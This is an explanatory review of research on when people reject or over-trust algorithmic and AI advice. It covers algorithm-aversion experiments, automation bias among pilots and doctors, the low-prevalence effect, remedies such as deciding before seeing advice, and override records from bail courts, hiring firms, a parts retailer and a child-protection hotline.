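This is weak evidence about expertise. Accuracy was compared on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but sanctions were imposed, so anyone whose initial estimate was higher did better by ignoring it. The groups also differed in more than their jobs (67 of the 70 professionals were men). Finally, a person who discounts all advice equally is stubborn rather than averse to algorithms.

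### How design produces the headline

The 2015 and 2019 results conflict much less than the papers' titles do. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen how the model performed preferred it to the human or were roughly indifferent. People turned away from the model only after watching it err, and the 2019 experiments never showed participants an error.

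The choices people made in the two research programmes vary with the alternative on offer and with what they knew about the model.

| Experiment | Alternative to the model | What people knew about the model | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Another participant's forecast | Analysts had built it | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Own forecast | Analysts had built it | 66% |
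| Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), test scores, online | Own forecasts | Also its average error | 47% |
| The same, with forecasts adjustable by 2 to 10 percentiles | Own forecasts | Also its average error | 70% |

The safest comparisons are between the two airline rows and between the two test-score rows, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. The drop from 66% to 47% could come from mentioning an average error, but the task and the payments also changed.

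The experiments also measured different decisions. Participants in 2015 chose whether to use the algorithm before seeing any of the cases that would count, and could not change their minds. That resembles deciding whether to withdraw a system altogether. Weight on advice, the 2019 measure, records how far someone moves in a single case after seeing the output, which is closer to a partial override. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a stranger's 0.30 appears to appreciate algorithms, but she might well pick her own guess if she had to choose between it and the algorithm's, and so appear averse. The 2015 design is therefore more relevant to a manager who wants to know whether staff will keep a system after a visible failure, and the 2019 design to one who wants to know how far they will follow a new tool's suggestions.

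### What the pooled studies add

By the early 2020s, researchers had enough experiments to ask when people prefer algorithms and when they prefer humans. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment, and that otherwise they prefer the human.

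To test this, coders rated 93 kinds of decision on both dimensions. The ratings marked fraud detection as a job for AI, but not therapy, job interviews or medical diagnosis. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) explains that, according to the theory, people in those situations want someone who can see their circumstances as unique. That would explain why some patients prefer a doctor even to a more accurate machine.

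The researchers expressed preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between average responses to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations. People favoured AI by 0.27 where both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50, conventionally a medium-sized effect, elsewhere. Individual studies varied a lot around these averages. After removing eight outlying results, the researchers predict in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that 80% of new studies meeting both conditions would fall between −0.14 and 0.67. A sound new experiment could therefore find a mild preference for humans even when both conditions hold.

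Across the studies, appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for software, in countries with low unemployment, and when each participant judged only one source instead of comparing both. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Most relevant to supervisors, appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did. Staff surveyed about a new tool may therefore favour it more in their answers than in their later decisions.

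The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that distinguishes people who only evaluate a piece of advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong preference for human advice among those who must decide. In many experiments, participants only evaluate the advice, so the results could overstate how welcome AI advice would be to a loan officer or a nurse.

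By contrast, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) concluded in *Not all AI is created equal* that consumer resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. They analysed 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found that aversion was weaker in experiments closer to real conditions. Aversion also declined over the years, especially in judgements of competence, and they estimated that it was near zero in the most recent studies. Qin and colleagues' averages come from studies published between 2000 and 2022, so they mostly describe people who had never used a capable chatbot.

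The dispute isn't over. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, combined 468 results and found that customers on average respond less favourably to AI agents. Their data cover firms that replaced people with AI and firms that added it to a process that had none. Customers' reactions to a chatbot are in any case a poor guide to those of supervisors, who are judging whether an output is right rather than how they are treated.

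*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on reducing algorithm aversion, combined 89 results from 32 studies and found a modest average benefit of 0.23, on a scale much like Cohen's *d*. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues call two of these changes promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

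Neither of these gives a reviewer any information about the case in front of her. If they make her more likely to accept correct and wrong outputs alike, she will override fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer errors. Whether that helps depends on how often the system errs. A study that counts only how many people use the algorithm would record the change as a success whether or not it improved decisions.

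### Beliefs or dislike

Someone may prefer a human's answer because they think humans are more often right, or because they dislike taking answers from a machine. Evidence that the machine is accurate can change that belief, but it may not reduce the dislike.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a way to separate the two. A person reads an answer, knows whether it came from a human or an algorithm, and decides whether to approve it. Her bias in favour of humans is

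w × (believed ability of humans − believed ability of algorithms) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

where w is the weight she puts on her prior beliefs as opposed to the answer in front of her. It follows the same Bayesian logic as the robo-advice model, so w is large when the answer is hard to judge and small when it is easy. Suppose she believes humans are better by 10 points and dislikes algorithms by the equivalent of 2. If w is 1/2, her bias is 5 + 2 = 7. If the answer is easy to check and w is 1/10, it is 1 + 2 = 3. The part due to belief fades as answers get easier to judge, and the part due to dislike stays put.

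In March 2025, Antoniou had 349 people in the UK mark five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect, paying 50p for each right verdict. Three of the five answers were correct. Some participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got policy questions that called for judgement. The answers were the same whether they were attributed to economists, to chatbots or to nobody.

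Antoniou found no aversion to the chatbots' answers. On the judgement questions, where the model predicts the most bias, they did about as well as the economists' answers. On the mathematical questions, the two sources were equivalent to within 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to +5, or about three-quarters of one answer. Each group she compared had fewer than 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a smaller bias. She also notes that beliefs and dislikes could in principle cancel out if they pointed in opposite directions, though she saw no sign of this. Her data also suggest a different worry, as about 19% of people given the judgement questions marked all five answers as correct when two were wrong.

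The earlier experiments fit neither explanation neatly. Beliefs account for much of the 2015 result, because people lost confidence in the model when they saw its errors. But seeing the model perform put people off it by more than their loss of confidence can explain. Dietvorst and colleagues could not tell whether people really disdained the model or the confidence scale was too crude to register the full loss. In the slight-adjustment experiments, people also became more favourable to another person's forecasts once they could change them, which suggests a motive that is not specific to machines. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, accordingly list a desire for agency first among the causes. A plain dislike of algorithms has the least support in tasks with a right answer. It may be stronger in personal matters such as medicine, where Qin and colleagues found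 that people want a human even when the machine is better.

### From volunteers to professionals

Most of these participants were students or online workers doing a one-off task that took a few minutes. In the first admissions experiment, picking the wrong forecaster cost them an average of 40 cents. They would not have to explain a bad forecast to anyone, so the experiments cannot show whether fear of blame would have made them more or less likely to use the model.

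Like the loan officers in Libby's bankruptcy study, participants in the forecasting experiments had no private information, so they also lacked the best reason for overriding. Such experiments are good at exposing false overrides but provide little evidence of how many errors a better-informed supervisor would catch.

The volunteers also had no professional position to defend. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and suggested that aversion may be stronger among those whose forecasts an algorithm threatens to replace. If so, experiments with volunteers understate it. But a professional who works with a system for years can learn where it fails, which nobody could do in 15 practice rounds, and might then override it less often and more accurately.

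In a survey by Scott Vrieze and William Grove, published in 2009 and cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making predictions about patients. But a count of non-users doesn't show whether a psychologist distrusts a good formula, has no suitable one for the patient, or has no time to apply one.

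## Experiments on accepting wrong machine advice

Psychologists who study cockpits looked for the opposite of algorithm aversion. They gave people an automated aid that was usually right, made it fail at chosen moments, and counted how often people still relied on it.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is following a wrong output. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a fraud detector raises no alert and nobody looks at the account.

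### Students and pilots in the simulator

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

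Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They did better by about 11 events on the 88 where the aid worked and worse by about 6 on the 12 where it failed. At the same effects per event, the aid would have to fail on more than about 20% of events to do more harm than good. However, the students added almost nothing as a check on the aid. Obeying it blindly would have produced 88 correct responses, only 0.7 fewer than they managed, although they could have caught all 12 failures by looking at their instruments.

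On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots also followed false warnings. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough evidence to act on.

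In another experiment, Skitka's team tested several safeguards on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students that they must verify had no reliable effect. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of a possible six, but did not reduce errors of omission. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but has no cue to check anything when the aid misses a problem and stays silent.

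Accountability had mixed effects. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students whom they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable in *Automation Bias*, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable made fewer errors, though the researchers looked for this correlation afterwards. Perhaps the experiment added little to the responsibility that the pilots already felt.

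Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that both kinds of error depend partly on attention. When several tasks compete, people neglect the one that the machine seems to be handling. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions did not prevent it. Their account fits cockpits and control rooms well. It is less complete for a doctor or loan officer who reads one file at a time, because later experiments found automation bias even when people had only one task, particularly when the output was hard to check.

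### Doctors and planted errors

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice in cases whose answers they know. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

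A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in AI. The course covered how to evaluate AI output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

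The doctors who were offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If all the harm fell on the three altered cases, reasoning scores for those cases dropped by about 28 points. The course did not make doctors immune to flawed advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all of them had taken it. The trial also cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI.

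*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support greatly improved their accuracy and wrong support pushed it below the unaided level. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors and were about equally likely to notice false statements and missing information.

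The harm can be much smaller when the advice is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of them. The pathologists lost a correct diagnosis by adopting its error in 12 readings, but their overall accuracy rose.

Some of this deference may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written entirely by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy under either label. An experiment without a human adviser for comparison cannot separate automation bias from a general readiness to take advice.

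### Knowing a little about AI

Familiarity with AI might make people either more trusting or more careful. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both effects among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

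Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after 20% of AI recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They describe this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

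But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the peak alone doesn't show that beginners relied on the AI too much. A better measure is the share of changes that went in the right direction. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. However, only 25 people were at the top of the scale, having answered both questions about AI correctly.

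In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would reveal the answer, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether AI or human, had undergone extensive testing. This information made little difference to the young members of the public.

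Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI, but they did not assign anyone to either, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public did. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to count people who were already right, and had no reason to switch, as having rejected the advice. It covers 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice were included (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions).

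### Why rare errors slip through

Some of these trials used advice that was wrong in 30% or 50% of cases, but a system with that error rate would rarely be adopted. Good systems make few errors, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn.

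People miss rare targets partly because they don't expect to find them. After many images with no target, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. This is partly sensible, because a faint suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm when targets are rare. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches in which 10% or 50% of the images held a target. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

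Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 outputs had the same miss rates as Wolfe's participants. If the system were wrong half the time, she would miss 35 of its 500 errors. If it were wrong 1% of the time, she would miss 3 of its 10. She would miss fewer errors with the better system, but she would be about four times as likely to miss any given error. Reviewing a loan file is different from searching an image, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the catch rate in the arithmetic of overriding may fall as the system improves.

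In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In an economic model by Bastani and Cachon, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) summarises, the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate, so paying for vigilance may become less practical.

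Trials with many planted errors therefore overstate the total harm a good system would do. They may also understate the share of its errors that people would miss, because frequent mistakes give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

### What the remedies achieve

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is poor. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An explanation that directs a loan officer to a missed payment on page three of a bank statement would meet that condition, but a list of weights for 200 variables would not, and might only make the output look more authoritative. In some experiments, explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

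Better displays can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

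Scores that show how strongly the system favours an answer have done little better. Three earlier experiments tested similarity scores in face matching, where people judge whether two photographs show the same person. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that the scores did not reduce reliance on wrong advice in any of the three. One experiment found a slight improvement, but only when the advice was correct.

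Another option is to hide the output when the system is unsure, much as McLaughlin and Spiess proposed in their theory of recommendations. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). A hospital that worries most about missed disease might be better off showing the uncertain predictions.

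Letting people decide when to see the advice made little difference to their overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues had 80 people judge 160 pairs of faces, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In half of the trials the AI's verdict appeared with the faces, and in the other half people had to press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. People benefited less from correct advice when they had to ask for it. They also seemed to be misled less by wrong advice, but that difference could have been chance. They agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its verdict than when it appeared automatically.

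Requiring people to decide before they see the advice has better support. *AI Watchdog* describes this as a more reliable remedy than explanations in one-off decisions. The requirement is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a group of methods that interrupt automatic acceptance. But three such methods failed when 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants less inclined towards effortful thinking.

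Making a judgement before seeing a machine's advice doesn't guarantee a good final decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they crossed the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting 29 errors and abandoning 38 correct answers. Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

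Paying people for accuracy has produced more encouraging results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with neither advice nor a financial stake declined to answer 35% of the time, compared with 1% for those given AI advice. Adding a financial stake raised this only to 7%, but it also made people more willing to overrule the AI, and they got more answers right.

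Organisations can also make it easier to correct the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. A bank that requires a long form for every override may therefore discourage officers from correcting the model's mistakes as well as from making needless changes.

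### One reviewer, two failures

Suppose a loan officer reads a file in the morning, decides to approve it, and then sees that the model recommends rejection. She remembers a customer the model recommended rejecting last month who has paid on time ever since, so she overrides the model. In the afternoon she has 40 routine applications, each with the model's recommendation at the top and figures that would take an hour to verify. She accepts every recommendation. She might reject a correct output in the morning and accept a wrong one in the afternoon without changing her opinion of the model.

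The volunteers who turned against Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model had seen the right answers and knew how far off its forecasts had been. The radiologists, by contrast, saw a suggestion before they had committed to a rating, and it came from a product whose first ten suggestions had been correct. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust in a system collapsed after they saw errors, even though it was performing within expected bounds.

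Confidence in their own ability also makes people less likely to defer to a machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for people who had got them all wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* similarly reports that experts and self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. The same confidence could lead them to reject correct advice.

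The task matters as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and may have wanted to finish quickly. But the mammogram experiment showed that expertise offers limited protection.

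In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of its correct ones. Their catch rate was thus about three times their false-override rate, the same ratio as for the weaker supervisor in the arithmetic of overriding. At that ratio, their overrides would do more harm than good unless the system was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

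## Override records from courts, hiring, shops and child protection

Court and company records are harder to interpret than experiments in which researchers plant the errors and so know the right answer to every case. In the records, people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see.

### The missing outcomes

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if the judge had released him.

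The outcomes of a judge's release decisions can't be compared directly with an algorithm's, because there is no record of how the people the judge jailed would have behaved if released. This is called the selective-labels problem. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 120 (15%) miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm would also have released 800 people, including 700 of the same ones. Of those 700, 90 got into trouble. The other 30 who did were among the 100 people the judge released against the algorithm's advice. In place of those 100, the algorithm would have released 100 people whom the judge jailed. Its rate could therefore have been anywhere from 11%, if none of them had got into trouble, to 24%, if all of them had.

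The judge may have jailed some defendants for a good reason that isn't in the data, which would make them riskier than their scores suggest. The outcomes of released defendants with the same scores are therefore an unreliable substitute for the missing outcomes of those who were jailed.

Courts that assign cases by rota make it possible to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a lenient colleague of this judge releases nearly everyone whom the algorithm would release, and 13% of them get into trouble. Because chance decided which judge each defendant saw, about 13% of the first judge's 800 low-scoring defendants, or 104, would also have got into trouble if he had released them all. Under the algorithm, then, 13% of released defendants would have got into trouble, compared with 15% under the judge. Only about 14 of the 100 people he jailed against its advice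 would have misbehaved.

In most courts, no judge releases everyone below the cutoff. Researchers can then plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extend the trend to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. The estimate depends on which line they fit, but only slightly if several judges already release close to 100%.

### Sixty-two bail judges

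Angelova, Dobbie and Yang applied this method to a large mid-Atlantic US city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025). Their 2023 working paper, which has the same headline results and gives the detailed figures, covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

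Even if a lenient judge agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier, she will release some whom it would detain. To separate leniency from skill, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

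The comparison with random release is the less certain of the two, with a standard error of 14 points. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. The rate among those the judges did release was 15.9%. On these figures, releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit misconduct.

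The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust, though it depends heavily on the near-random assignment. Without that assignment, the share of judges who did worse could have been anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious calculation, which extended each trend only as far as the most lenient judge had gone, still put the share at 87% or more. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges who seemed to do poorly were concentrating on the worst crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

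The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64.

To find out what set the better judges apart, the economists separated judges who had very likely done worse than the algorithm from the rest. The weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the better group's was 1.5 points below it. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, party, sex, race and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

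The better and weaker judges differed in their use of private information. The economists trained new algorithms to imitate each group's decisions, using only the data that the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so whatever else they took into account was helping, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were easier on defendants when court staff had noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

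The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a person on pretrial release had been rearrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* shows the largest drop, about 12 points, two shifts after the case. The better judges barely reacted. Across all the judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, and misconduct did not measurably decrease.

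Part of the better judges' advantage may come from setting conditions that improved defendants' behaviour, rather than from better predictions about whom to release. These judges ordered drug or alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often than the weaker judges, and pretrial supervision 13 points more often.

Letting only the better judges override would be difficult, because even the court's roughly 600 cases per judge were generally too few to tell reliably how good any one judge was.

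### When the recommendation takes the blame

Judges may also change how often they depart from an algorithm without changing their minds about its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows this with a natural experiment in Kentucky. Staff there scored each defendant from 0 to 24 by adding up points, including seven for a new charge while another case was pending. They classed 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and told the judge the level by telephone. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges require no money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason as short as "flight risk".

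About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges released 31% of them without money bail. Albright estimates that the law raised that share by 15 percentage points, an increase of about half.

She then looked at defendants near the cutoff, where scores of 13 and 14 imply almost the same risk. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those who scored 14. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, partly because the "moderate" label for a 13 sounds better than the "high" label for a 14. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are the effect of the recommendation. This is an increase of about 40%, since 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail.

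However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80% of cases, and that correcting for the rest could reduce the effect to 4.6 points, an increase of about 30%. She therefore concludes that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases.

She also checked people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that they are low risk, yet lenient decisions rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

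Albright explains this by liability. Once the legislature has recommended release, a judge no longer takes all the blame if the person she releases commits a crime. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's theory. It also fits a case Albright mentions, in which a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail decision had gone against the risk assessment.

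But nobody measured blame, and some judges may have followed the recommendation simply because it was in a statute and showed what the legislature wanted. Albright's results also cover judges' decisions but not how the defendants later behaved, so they don't show whether the extra leniency was wise. About half of the eligible defendants still faced money bail after the law took effect.

Electoral pressure can also change how often judges follow an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little throughout. Someone who looked only at the override rate might have wrongly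 concluded that the judges were starting to trust the algorithm.

Fear of blame could also partly explain how judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted to violent rearrests. Angelova and colleagues attribute the reaction to a vivid event distorting the judges' sense of risk. Albright points out that such an event may instead draw public attention to lenient judges, which would make every release riskier for them personally.

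### Hiring managers and shop merchants

Employers and shops can measure results more directly than courts can, though an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied the introduction of a job test at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation on each applicant. An earlier version of the paper, which covered 131 of the firms' locations, estimated that people hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

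Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from and found that those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. The economists reasoned that if managers overruled the test because they knew something about the applicant, those who did so most often should have hired at least as well as the others. They conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

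Comparing managers in this way avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it uses only the people they hired. But applicants were not assigned to managers at random, a weakness the bail study does not share. A manager at an unpopular location might have to make more exceptions and also lose staff faster. An average across managers also doesn't show that any particular exception was wrong.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment run by a retailer of car replacement parts. The retailer's merchants could overrule its data-driven tool for making decisions about products. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

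The average combines different results for newer and older products. Merchants' changes raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, and lowered them on products that were mature or in decline. This is probably because a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from. For example, a merchant might expect brake sales to rise, before the sales figures show it, because a popular car is nearing the age at which its brakes wear out. After ten years of sales, the tool's data covers most of what the merchant has seen, and is probably more accurate than the merchant's memory. A supervisor with the same skill also does more good on new products, because the system makes more errors there.

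A retailer that looked only at the average would abolish all overrides, including the profitable ones. It could instead keep overrides for new products. That rule would be easier to apply than one based on each merchant's skill, because everyone can see how long a product has been on sale.

### A faulty score at a child-protection hotline

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where people call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect and a screener decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, screeners also saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated by a model from public records about the people involved in the call. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screener saw a "mandatory" label and needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

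A software fault caused some database queries to return zeros instead of the correct values, so the model produced wrong scores for some families. Most of these were close to the right score, but a few were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the scores screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores shown, using data from 11,802 calls.

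Screeners often acted as though they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% otherwise. The outcomes supported their decisions. Among the families investigated in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

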